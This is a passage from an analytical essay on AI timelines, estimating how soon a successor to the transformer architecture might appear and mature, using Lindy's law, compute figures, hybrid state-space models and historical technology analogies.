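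These numbers shouldn't be used as a current forecast of AGI, because Davidson deliberately ignored how good AI systems already were, and they have improved greatly since 2021. A commenter on the same LessWrong explainer, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, also objected that the "first trial" has no clear meaning, although the result depends heavily on it. Still, effort is a better unit than years, and we can use it in Alexander's rule.

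Suppose research effort has grown by a constant percentage every year since 2017. We then put the total effort since 2017 into Lindy's formula in place of the years elapsed, and work out how long the field would take to supply the further effort the formula predicts.

| Yearly growth in effort | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
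| 4% | 2.4 years | 6.6 years | 16 years |
| 11% | 1.8 years | 4.6 years | 10 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 2.5 years | 5 years |

Growth in effort shortens the long waits most, because most of the effort would come in the later years. If effort stays constant, the rule gives a one-in-four chance that the wait will exceed 27 years. If effort grows 11 percent a year for the whole period, that figure drops to 10 years.

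Compute would be a poor measure of effort here. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year. With that growth rate, the same formula gives a 76 percent chance of a breakthrough each year, and a less than one in 100,000 chance of having none from 2018 to 2026. So unless someone has already found the transformer's successor, more compute doesn't produce new architectures at anything like that rate.

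Growth also undermines Gott's assumption that we are not observing at a special moment. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that far more people become interested in AI forecasts as AI gets closer. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of everyone who ever asks about the wait will do so during the last doubling. This would make short waits more likely, though Caves's objection applies here too, because the argument describes a typical observer and we already know what year it is.

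### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The table assumes that a researcher achieves as much in a year now as in 2017. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives a strong reason to doubt this. It found that across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort was rising while each researcher achieved less. For decades, chipmakers regularly doubled the density of their chips, a trend known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of 6 to 7 percent a year.

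If ideas in AI get harder to find at the same rate, 11 percent growth in researchers amounts to about 4 percent growth in useful effort. The median wait is then 6.6 years, instead of the 4.6 in the 11 percent row. If the rising difficulty fully offsets the growth in researchers, the wait returns to Alexander's nine years. That would fit the broader pattern in the working-paper version, where Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) attribute steady exponential growth to rising effort that offsets falling productivity.

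Their findings therefore support Alexander's claim that advances come at a roughly constant rate, but not his "upper bound". Nine years is an upper limit on the median wait only if the number of AI researchers keeps growing faster than the field's problems get harder. If hiring slows, perhaps because investors lose patience, the median wait could be longer.

A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions how Bloom and colleagues measure progress. They use percentages, so each doubling of chip density counts as an equal step, even though it adds twice as many transistors as the one before. Someone who counted transistors would conclude that researchers had become more productive. It isn't obvious which measure suits a search for one new architecture. The chip evidence is also about improving a known technology, and finding an unknown one may be harder or easier.

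### It may already be published

All these estimates assume that people would notice the breakthrough when it appeared. But a paper describing the transformer's successor may already have been published, and may seem as narrow as the transformer paper did in 2017.

Even people in the field can miss what is happening. One reader of Astral Codex Ten quit a PhD programme in AI in 2016 because deep learning seemed like a fad. By Alexander's dates, deep learning was then six years old and the transformer was a year away.

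Lindy's law gives a rough estimate of the chance that the successor already exists. Suppose people take three years to notice a breakthrough. Then all we know is that nobody had published one by 2023, six years after the transformer. The chance that somebody published one in the next three years is 3/(6 + 3), or one in three. If people take only a year to notice, the chance is 1/(8 + 1), or 11 percent.

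The lower figure fits the transformer better. OpenAI built the first GPT on it within a year, though specialists took longer to see how far it would scale. A successor could be harder to spot if its advantages appear only at large scale. A laboratory could also have found it and kept it secret.

Alexander expects this to be a small problem. If LLMs stopped improving, he predicts "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try ideas they "already have lying around". That is plausible if one of those ideas works, but the right one may not be among them, and testing them properly takes large training runs. If models improved a little less each year instead of stopping, managers could also spend a long time arguing about whether progress had stalled.

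### Who is paying for the search?

It's hard to say how much money goes into looking for a successor to the transformer, because the same research budgets also pay for better data, better training and improvements to the transformer itself. Some of the spending is visible, such as the funding for LeCun's AMI Labs and Sutskever's SSI.

In June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, from Google. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said Shazeer will lead its research on AI architecture (Hindustan Times, *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*). Shazeer will both look for new architectures and keep developing the transformer, according to the Chinese journalist 龙玥 in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*.

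Financial Express reports that Google paid $2.7 billion to rehire Shazeer in 2024, while Hindustan Times describes a licensing deal that valued his start-up at $2.5 billion. Either figure gives only a rough idea of how much laboratories will pay for people who might find the next architecture, because Google was also paying for a licence and then put Shazeer to work on Gemini, its existing line of models.

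Some sceptics complain that the success of LLMs takes money and attention away from other ideas, and Chollet blames OpenAI for this. Alexander disagrees with the sceptics overall, but he too says that laboratories won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while scaling works. Hindustan Times reported that, according to former Google employees, the company's researchers need to navigate internal politics to get computing power, and an unproven architecture is presumably difficult to argue for. Shazeer's new job is evidence that OpenAI, at least, isn't waiting for LLMs to fail, though he may spend most of his time improving the transformer.

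Money could arrive quickly if researchers agreed on what was missing. In one online debate, a participant predicted that companies would then hire large numbers of mathematicians, neurobiologists and even philosophers, and wouldn't mind wasting most of the money because the prize would be so large. The sceptics now disagree about whether the problem is the architecture, the training or the data, so there is no single project to fund.

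If the complaint about funding is right, it also weakens the case for a long search, because nine years without a successor are much weaker evidence that one is hard to find if hardly anyone was looking. Suppose the search since 2017 adds up to only three years of work at the pace laboratories could manage if they tried. By Lindy's law, the median wait would be three years from when they start trying. If they don't start until LLMs stop improving, and that happens in 2032, the median date is 2035, the same as Alexander's.

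## Would a new architecture take a decade to mature?

A new architecture could probably catch up with today's best models in well under ten years, because laboratories already own the computers that transformer development had to wait for. How much longer it would need to reach superintelligence is harder to estimate, since no architecture has done so. Commenters on an Effective Altruism Forum post debated the number of years in detail in October 2025.

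### Seven years or forty-one

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, put the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1 percent. Bouchard's definition requires AGI to be as reliable, adaptable and creative as a person, and to learn from as few examples. Most of the post is about the weaknesses of LLMs, but Bouchard also argued that a new paradigm, even if found soon, was extremely unlikely to get from conception to working AGI within seven years.

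Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied by imagining someone in 2018 hearing a prediction about LLMs, an approach that then consisted of a paper or two and that almost nobody took seriously. Within seven years, companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it and researchers would write 40,000 papers about it. No AI in 2018 could pass an eighth-grade science test, but LLMs would pass PhD qualifying exams in every field. Byrnes argued that the listener would have called this extremely unlikely, even though it happened. He doesn't expect LLMs to become AGI, but used them to show how far a paradigm can get in seven years. He suggested starting from roughly even odds that a new one could reach AGI in that time.

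Bouchard answered that the example fails either way. If LLMs lead to AGI, seven years were not enough. People who expected AGI soon mostly thought it would take another two to seven years, or 9 to 14 in total. If LLMs don't lead to AGI, their fast progress doesn't show that the same amount of progress would get a different approach to AGI.

Byrnes's example shows that seven years can be enough for a huge rise in ability. The many ideas from 2018 that went nowhere don't weaken it, because Bouchard is already assuming that somebody has found the right idea. Bouchard is right that there is no precedent for AGI in seven years, but one failure to reach it in that time is weak evidence that it is "extremely unlikely". After one failure, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a one-in-three chance, and it would take nine to bring the chance below 10 percent. This crude rule puts the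 odds somewhere between Byrnes's view and Bouchard's.

Pressed for a reason, Bouchard said the belief was an intuition from watching AI research, and offered a slower example. Backpropagation dates from 1970, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular, from 2011, so that idea took 41 years. (AlexNet in fact came out in 2012.)

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) attributes much of that wait to a lack of suitable computers. Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep networks by 1989. But training a network mostly means multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and the ordinary processors of the time had to fetch all their data from memory through a single channel, which made this slow. Deep networks became practical only when researchers began using graphics processors (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and films. In 2012, a Google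 team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

The 41 years therefore show how long the lack of a suitable computer can delay an idea. They are a good precedent for a successor that needs a new kind of chip, but not for one that runs on the chips laboratories already have.

Two days later, Bouchard cited better evidence. LeCun published a research plan in 2022 and said in 2024 that it would take "at least a decade and probably much more" to reach human-level AI, for a total of at least 12 years. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who published a rival plan in 2022, gave a 25 percent chance of understanding intelligence by 2030. Bouchard regards both dates as goals, which suggests that the real times would be longer. But both plans had important parts still to be invented,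 so the 12 years include the time needed to invent them as well as the time needed for the architecture to mature.

Later in the thread, Byrnes agreed that a line of research takes much longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence. He disputed only the time from the last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. He guessed that if LeCun's approach works, superintelligence will come zero to two years after it starts to impress people like Bouchard. So part of the disagreement was about when to start counting. An approach that already has ten years of unnoticed work behind it could mature quickly, but one that somebody first thinks of in 2030 would still need that work.

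### A million times more compute

ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that a successor architecture would not need that long, because most of the five years was spent scaling up and "we've already scaled up". We can check how much scaling there was using published figures.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the training compute of their larger 2017 model by multiplying the training time by the number of processors and their speed:

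3.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 8 processors × 9.5 × 10¹² operations per second ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹

GPT-3 used about 14,000 times as much computation as the 2017 model. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 67 times GPT-3's total and roughly 900,000 times the 2017 model's. The last two columns of the table show how long the same amounts of computation would take today in a hypothetical laboratory with 100,000 modern processors, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

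| Model | Released | Training compute | Time on 100,000 modern processors | Time at a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger 2017 transformer | June 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2 hours | 22 hours |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 days | 2 months |

Most of the growth came before GPT-3, and part of it didn't depend on better chips. The 2017 model was small even for its time, since some earlier translation systems it was compared with had used about 50 times as much compute. Laboratories could have trained a much larger transformer straight away if they had known it was worth the money.

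Scaling probably took up "most" of the 65 months between the transformer paper and ChatGPT. The first 12 months went on the recipe for the first GPT. The next 23, up to GPT-3, went mainly on making the model larger. In the last 30, OpenAI and others trained larger models but also corrected the scaling rules and added training on human ratings. Alexander is right if scaling took up at least ten of those 30 months, which seems likely because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT.

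Laboratories also needed those years to become convinced that scaling works. They paid for each larger model because the previous one had done better than expected. They would need new evidence that a successor to the transformer scales too, but they have now seen scaling succeed once and already have data centres.

The six days in the table cover only one successful training run at GPT-4's scale, and GPT-4 was far from AGI. If superintelligence needs more compute than any laboratory has, a new architecture would have to wait for new data centres, just as LLMs would. Alexander thinks laboratories could soon have enough compute to train models the size of a human brain, but nobody knows how much computation a brain does.

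Bouchard cites a common guess of 10¹⁸ operations a second for the brain's computation. If that is right, the laboratory in the table could run 40 brain-sized AIs at once, while a researcher's eight processors of the same kind would be about 300 times too slow to run one. Bouchard worries that this researcher may have the right idea but no means of testing it. Byrnes believes the brain needs much less computation than today's LLMs, in which case a small team could make a lot of progress.

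### Chips and software built for transformers

Byrnes also argued that a new paradigm would benefit from software that was much worse or didn't exist in 2018. A commenter called titotal replied that much of that software is tuned to the current approach. titotal added that someone in 2020 could have pointed to all the computing behind Google searches and concluded that LLMs would be instantaneous.

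Byrnes thought the comparison supported his view, since tools that companies built for large databases and cloud computing from 2010 to 2015 later made deep learning easier. Bouchard agreed about general tools, such as those that package a program to run on any machine, but doubted that software designed for deep learning would help with ideas outside it. The objection is limited, because LeCun and Sutskever both want to keep deep learning.

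Chips are harder to adapt than software. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The transformer plausibly won this way. Attention and the ordinary layers between attention steps consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very well. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how a design that trains efficiently then attracts better tools, larger experiments and more money, until its dominance looks inevitable. The essay adds that this does not prove the alternatives are superior.

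Capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition, are an example of a design that lost the lottery. They were meant to help a network recognise rotated objects and identify how parts fit into a whole. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Chip companies have little reason to fix such a problem for an unproven design. When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and was worth making only if people would use it for more than three years.

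The loss of speed can be large even when only the chip changes. Engineers have spent years speeding up attention on GPUs, but *FlyWheel* (2026) reports that those improvements don't carry over directly to TPUs, which arrange data differently. Its new TPU software ran attention up to 4.14 times as fast as one existing program and up to 1.8 times as fast as another. If a fourfold gain was still available for an operation as heavily used as attention, the first software for a new operation could easily run at a tenth of the speed it eventually reaches.

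A tenfold slowdown would stretch a run the size of GPT-4's from six days to two months, which would be annoying but would not delay anything by a decade. A thousandfold slowdown would stretch it to 17 years. The architecture would then need its own chips, and somebody would have to order them two or three years in advance, before anyone had shown that the architecture worked in a large model.

It therefore matters a great deal whether a successor consists mainly of matrix multiplication, and most current candidates do. LeCun's video models use transformers as encoders, and *FlyWheel* includes fast TPU software for Gated DeltaNet, one of attention's main rivals. But hardware lock-in may have shaped that list, because researchers tend to drop ideas that run badly on their machines.

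### Recipes, tests and reluctance to switch

A laboratory that switched to a new architecture would have to work out again how to train its models. Some of the work since 2017 would carry over to any system that reads and writes text, including cleaned-up data, test questions, human ratings and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. Other parts, such as the learning rate and the best balance between model size and data, depend on the architecture. Researchers took two years just to correct the published advice about that balance for the transformer.

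Even a modest change raises questions that take time to answer. Mamba, a layer that can replace attention, came out in December 2023. Almost two years later, *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) observed that nobody had clearly shared a systematic comparison of ways to combine it with attention. A system that didn't predict words at all would lose much more of the recipe. For instance, reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards chains of written steps, so a model that thinks in predicted video would need a different method.

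Testing a design at several sizes also takes time. Going from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁶ operations takes seven tenfold steps. At three months each, that is 21 months, and at six months each it is three and a half years. A laboratory could skip steps, but it would risk wasting a very expensive run.

In an interview with Potts (2022, *Podcast episode*), the computer scientist Sasha Rush said that laboratories avoid major changes because training a very large model requires them to plan years ahead, collect the compute and build the systems around it. Rush thought this could keep a better architecture out of use even if somebody had already invented it.

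Competition with the existing design makes this worse. If a laboratory gives a new architecture 1 percent of its compute, the new design has to be 100 times as efficient to match the laboratory's main model, which also gets better every few months.

Alexander thinks this reluctance would cause little delay. He thinks a new paradigm would most likely start where LLMs stop working and continue from there at the same rate.

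This is convincing if LLMs stop improving at everything. But if they keep getting better at mathematics and programming and never learn to do a job over several months, companies would still make money from them and see no stall that would prompt a switch. Work on the missing ability could then go without serious funding for years.

These delays overlap, since a laboratory can write software, adjust the recipe and prepare its next test at the same time. If the architecture suits existing chips, about two to four years seems a reasonable estimate for getting from a convincing small result to a model at today's frontier. If it needs new chips, four to seven years is a better guess. Either estimate could be too low if laboratories refuse to try the architecture, and neither includes the time from today's frontier to superintelligence.

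### How long did recent ideas take?

As a check on these guesses, the table shows how long four ideas from the past decade took to go from an early paper to use in a leading model.

| Idea | Early paper | Use in a leading model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | Google's Gemini 1.5, February 2024 | 7 years |
| Chain of thought with reinforcement learning | January 2022 (chain of thought only) | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | under 3 years |
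| Linear attention and state-space models | June 2020 and October 2021 | Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, September 2025, in three of every four layers | 4 to 5 years |
| Text diffusion | July 2021 | none known | over 5 years so far |

These lags, like the transformer's, depend on which start and end dates we choose. The first paper on mixtures of experts appeared in 1991, and counting from then would make the lag 33 years. The 2017 paper is a better start because it turned the idea into a layer for very large language networks. The end could be earlier than 2024, since there were unconfirmed reports that GPT-4 used the technique. Qwen3-Next was a strong model but not the best of its time, so the third lag may be too short.

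Reasoning spread fastest, perhaps because it changed only how models were trained and ran on existing networks and chips. Mixture of experts had to compete with ordinary layers that already worked. It is now common. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a blog post, says that over 60 percent of the frontier models released in 2025 used it, though secrecy about designs makes that figure uncertain.

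A company that wants to use a new architecture can turn a paper into a product within months. The Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model, four months after the Mamba paper it drew on. AI21 could move this quickly because Mamba layers fit into the same stack as attention layers, and the rest of the model was familiar.

Text diffusion shows that a promising idea can also remain little used. An ordinary LLM writes one token after another, while a diffusion model starts with a whole passage of hidden or scrambled tokens and improves all of it over several rounds. According to the same blog post, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model called LLaDA matched a Llama 3 model of that size, and Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion produced 1,479 tokens a second. Neither result led to a leading general model.

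*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) presents text diffusion as possibly better in the long run but lacking efficient hardware. Hardware can be only part of the reason it isn't widely used, because the network inside LLaDA, a text diffusion model, is a transformer and mostly does ordinary matrix multiplication. Text diffusion may not be enough of an improvement to justify rebuilding everything around it.

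None of the three completed lags reached ten years, which shows that a decade is not the usual time for a good idea to get from a paper into a large language model. But three cases are few, and they exclude ideas that never succeeded. All three ideas were also for parts of a model, and a wholly new architecture could take longer.

### Models that mix two designs

The transformer may never have a single successor, because laboratories are already mixing attention with other layers. Most of these hybrids use a state-space layer or a closely related one.

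A state-space layer reads a text in order and keeps a running summary, the state, as a fixed number of values. For each new word, it does two things:

h(t) = A h(t − 1) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

Here x(t) is the input for word t, h(t) is the state after that word, and y(t) is the output. A sets how much of the old state is kept, B sets how the new word is added to it, and C sets how the output is computed from the state. Mamba adjusts these steps to the current word, so it can learn to keep a name and ignore a filler word.

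This looks like the recurrent networks that the transformer replaced, but the old state only goes through multiplication and addition. An LSTM also bends the numbers through a curved function at every step, so a computer has to take the steps one by one. Without the curve, we can write out the state after three words in full:

h(3) = A²B x(1) + AB x(2) + B x(3)

Many processors can work on the terms at once, which removes the LSTM's main disadvantage in training.

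Linear attention starts from standard attention and ends up with nearly the same design. It removes the softmax, which lets a running summary replace the sum over all earlier words. Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen3-Next, also erases what it stored under a similar key before writing something new.

Because a state-space layer keeps a summary of fixed size, it needs much less computation than full attention on long texts. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of full attention grows with the square of the length. But the summary can't hold everything. If a user asks for a phone number from page three of a long document, the summary may no longer contain it, while attention can still retrieve it from the text.

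A hybrid model combines running-summary layers with full-attention layers. Qwen3-Next has three running-summary layers for each full-attention layer, and Jamba has seven. Every layer adds its result to the representation of each word, so the attention layers can use the output of earlier running-summary layers.

Using attention in fewer layers saves a lot of memory. While a transformer generates text, it stores keys and values for all earlier tokens in every attention layer. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts this at about 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and a text of a million tokens. The same model would store about 80 gigabytes with attention in one layer out of four, and about 40 gigabytes with attention in one out of eight.

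Researchers at Ai2, a non-profit institute, found that the difference between hybrids and transformers depends on the type of word, which doesn't show in the average error over all words. Hybrids had a particular advantage on words such as nouns and verbs, possibly because their recurrent layers keep track of the situation in a text. In artificial tests, hybrids were better at following people and objects through a story, while transformers were better at closing brackets correctly. This is a good reason to combine recurrent layers with attention. Another reason to keep some full attention is mathematical. Alman and Yu proved that no alternative that uses less computation can match it on certain tasks, if a standard conjecture about computation holds.

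Several models released in 2026 are hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 keeps the three-to-one pattern of Qwen3-Next, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super combines Mamba layers, a few attention layers and mixture of experts. Ai2 is developing hybrids too.

Hybrids show that laboratories can replace most of the attention in a model within a few years and keep the rest of the recipe. But they mainly reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts. An architecture that gave AI an ability it now lacks might be harder to fit into the existing stack.

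### A bet on the transformer

Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle, a computer scientist who was at Harvard when Rush described the bet in 2022, bet that it will, and Rush bet that it will not. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition they bet on.

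Rush made the bet while he was preparing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years. He concluded that nothing important had changed in the core design, and that code from 2017 was still close to what people used. He was interested in S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to believe that someone in a lab with a small budget could invent something radically new. As early as October 2022, he told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet."

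Forecasters mostly agreed with him. In November 2025, the 19 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave the transformer a 98 percent chance. The odds on Manifold, where people bet play money, were lower, at 64 percent in April 2026.

The vague wording may account for some of that difference. According to one Manifold user who asked him, Rush counts a mixture of experts as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. Another user asked about hybrids such as Jamba, but the page shows no ruling from either man. For Rush to win, hybrids would probably have to lead most benchmarks, and the two men would have to agree that a hybrid isn't "Transformer-like". They may have trouble checking the first condition, because the companies with the highest scores keep their designs secret.

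Frankle could win even if someone has found a better design. Rush described the wager as a bet on how scientists behave as well as on the technology. He expected chipmakers to build the transformer into their hardware because it works now, which would make every alternative harder to explore. He thought this was probably the fastest way to get larger models in the short term, but bad for the field in the long term.

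## What can the history of other technologies show?

Past technologies took anywhere from a few years to more than a century to develop, so people on both sides of the argument can find a precedent. Sceptics cite electric motors, which took about forty years to make factories much more productive. People who expect fast progress cite the atomic bomb, which the United States built less than seven years after chemists discovered nuclear fission. But the first figure measures the time to an economic effect, while the second measures the time from a discovery to a working device. Most published figures don't measure maturation time.

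### How long have other technologies taken?

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measured the formative phase of 16 technologies that supply or use energy, from steam engines to mobile phones. This phase starts when a company first sells the technology in series and ends when 2.5 percent of its potential users have adopted it. For cars, it ran from 1888 to 1911. Across all 16 technologies, it lasted 22 years on average, ranging from 4 years for a method of refining oil to 85 years for stationary steam engines.

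Much of a technology's maturation can happen before this phase starts. The first wind turbine dates from 1887, but Bento and Wilson count from 1977, when series-produced turbines first went on sale in Denmark, and get 15 years. Counting from the first turbine would give 105 years. They also cite a survey of 30 American product innovations, which took an average of 30 years to reach the market after invention and another 14 before sales took off. The survey is better evidence for slow maturation than the 22-year average, although hardly anyone may have been working on the products for some of those 30 years.

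Even taken at face value, the 22-year average doesn't support the claim of "at least a decade", because three of the 16 technologies took less than ten years: the oil-refining method, jet aircraft (7 years) and coal power stations (9 years). The first two benefited from the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and companies shared their intellectual property.

Technologies that could easily replace an existing one took 17 years on average, compared with 31 for those that needed new infrastructure or new habits. Most of this difference comes from the steam engine, without which the 31-year average falls to about 20. A company could put a new architecture inside its chatbot without users having to change anything, but this may save much less time than the 14-year gap between the averages.

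All 16 technologies in the sample succeeded. Leaving out technologies that failed or are still in their formative phase probably makes the average too short. Bento and Wilson say their method can't be used to forecast new technologies, partly because some of their measures require knowing how far a technology eventually spread.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. A later paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found a delay of 41 years. Both papers found that the delay has shortened over time.

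*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) explains that the adoption lag in these studies is the time a technology takes to arrive in each country. If a technology reaches one country after 5 years and another after 85, the average lag is 45 years, even though the technology already worked in the first country 80 years before it reached the second. The lag is therefore mostly diffusion time.

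The website Resilience reports that a team led by Robert Gross of Imperial College London studied nuclear power, gas turbines, solar cells and wind turbines, and found that they took an average of 43 years to go from discovery to established use. That figure includes both the time needed to develop the technology and the time needed to build many power stations.

The research group AI Impacts studied 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, to see how often a technology suddenly gets far ahead of its previous trend (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The group measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century each.

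Explosives show how this works. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. At the old rate of one quadrupling per thousand years, getting from 2 to 4,500 would have taken

1,000 × ln(4,500 / 2) / ln(4) ≈ 5,600 years

The size of a jump doesn't show how long people had worked towards it. The group also chose many of its trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so Grace treats 32 percent, the share of trends that contained one, as an upper bound. The two AI trends were fairly smooth. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier progress in its image-recognition contest, and chess programs improved so steadily that being four years ahead of the trend stood out.

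Grace observed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a sudden improvement from a new architecture would be a reason to expect further fast progress. Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking.

### When is a past case comparable?

Before using a past technology to estimate how long a new architecture would take, we should ask four questions.

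1. Does the case measure the right lag? For the third premise, that is maturation time.
2. Did somebody choose the case because it was fast or slow? For any number of years, there is probably some invention that took that long.
3. Did people set the end point in advance? Historians tend to stop the clock at whatever later became famous.
4. Were the effort and the physical obstacles similar?

The choice of end point alone can change the estimate of how long a technology took to mature by a factor of several. The table gives two end points for each of four inventions, using dates from Bento and Wilson, from Grace, and from the writer Jason Crawford. Where the start and end years are both known, each figure is the difference between them.

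| Start | Earlier end point | Later end point |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's steam engine, 1712 | Wide use in factories: over 50 years | Steamships and locomotives: about 100 years |
| Benz's car, 1885 | Cars on sale in series: 3 years | 2.5 percent of potential American buyers: 26 years |
| Nuclear fission, 1938 | Atomic bomb: 7 years | 2.5 percent of the potential market for nuclear power: 29 years |
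| The Wright brothers' aeroplane, 1903 | Non-stop flight across the Atlantic: 16 years | Jet airliners in service: 49 years |

### Electric motors

A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft, and every machine had to stand where it could draw power from the shaft. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor kept the shaft and the layout, so they gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the factory.

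Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories needed new buildings and new ways of organising work. Workers got more freedom to make decisions, which changed whom companies hired and how they trained them. Owners in many industries had to work all this out by experiment. The economic historian Paul David described this history in "The Dynamo and the Computer", and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor summarise his findings in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025.

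This case fails the first test as evidence about when superintelligence will exist, because the motors already worked and the forty years were how long factories took to benefit from them. Another problem is that people cite the case because it was slow.

Electrification raised national productivity only after thousands of factory owners had each decided to rebuild their factories. The same need to rebuild could delay an AI laboratory whose new architecture ran poorly on existing chips and software. But a few companies that badly want a better model could rebuild both, and only one would have to succeed for the technology to exist.

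### Nuclear fission

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. This interval is the right one to use because it runs from a scientific discovery to a working device. The end point is also fair, since the project set out to produce a nuclear explosion.

Grace lists several reasons why the bomb was such a large jump. Fission released a form of energy that no explosive had used before. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The bomb also needed a critical mass of material, below which a chain reaction dies out.

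AI companies already spend more than that every year, but the bomb is still a poor comparison because physicists knew what they had to build. They could measure how uranium behaves, estimate how much of it a bomb would need and work out ways to produce it. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence. Scaling laws predict how a model's error will fall, but not the error at which the model will outperform the best human experts.

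People who cite the bomb also chose it because it was fast. Other nuclear projects from the same period were slower or failed. Nuclear power was first used commercially nine years after the bomb, and it took another 13 years to reach 2.5 percent of its potential market. Governments also backed breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. Bento and Wilson list the American breeder programme among the failures caused by pushing a technology before it was ready.

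Still, the atomic bomb shows that a group with a clear target and ample money can go from a laboratory discovery to a huge industrial project in under seven years, so a major technology doesn't have to take a decade after its discovery.

### Powered flight

George Cayley sketched an aeroplane with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799, but steam engines were too heavy to power one, and nobody had a lighter alternative. The solution came from the petrol engines that Daimler, Benz and others developed for road vehicles in the 1880s. In 1903 the Wright brothers flew with a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower that they and their mechanic had built.

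The engine was necessary, but it wasn't enough. Samuel Langley's engine had about four times the power of the Wrights', and his aeroplane fell into the Potomac nine days before they flew. The Wrights had also worked out how to steer and balance an aeroplane in the air, and much of their research went into that problem.

The wait of just over a century for powered flight was mostly time spent searching for a working design. For most of that period few people worked on the problem, and the Wrights paid for their own experiments, so the wait would be a poor guide to how long a well-funded industry needs. But it shows that a field can depend on a part whose development it doesn't control, as deep learning depended on graphics processors.

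The development of aeroplanes after 1903 is closer to maturation. The first flights covered only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic required a range of about 1,600 miles. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it non-stop in around 16 hours, about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liners. Grace points out that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed couldn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until they had the range to cross it, so years of improvement then showed up in the record all at once.

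AI could improve at some kinds of work in the same way. A system that makes a serious mistake every hour is not much use for a month-long project, however good the rest of its work is. If its reliability keeps improving, it may appear to make no progress on such projects for years and then become useful quite suddenly. Until then, its failures would be little evidence of how close it is to succeeding.

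### Neural networks

The case closest to a new architecture is the neural network itself. It was invented decades before there were suitable processors for it, as Hooker described, or enough data. AlexNet was trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection that did not exist before 2009.

Some of the wait may have been unnecessary. *Dwarkesh Patel dinner party* (Liu, 2025) records a conversation about why deep learning took everyone by surprise. One guest had read papers from the 1960s in which researchers scanned thousands of printed Chinese characters. The guest thought they could have collected 100,000, but "they just didn't think of it." MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that later became a standard test for neural networks, has 60,000 training examples. Someone also mentioned a much-cited 1992 paper that argued against scaling up neural networks after testing one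 with only four units in its middle layer.

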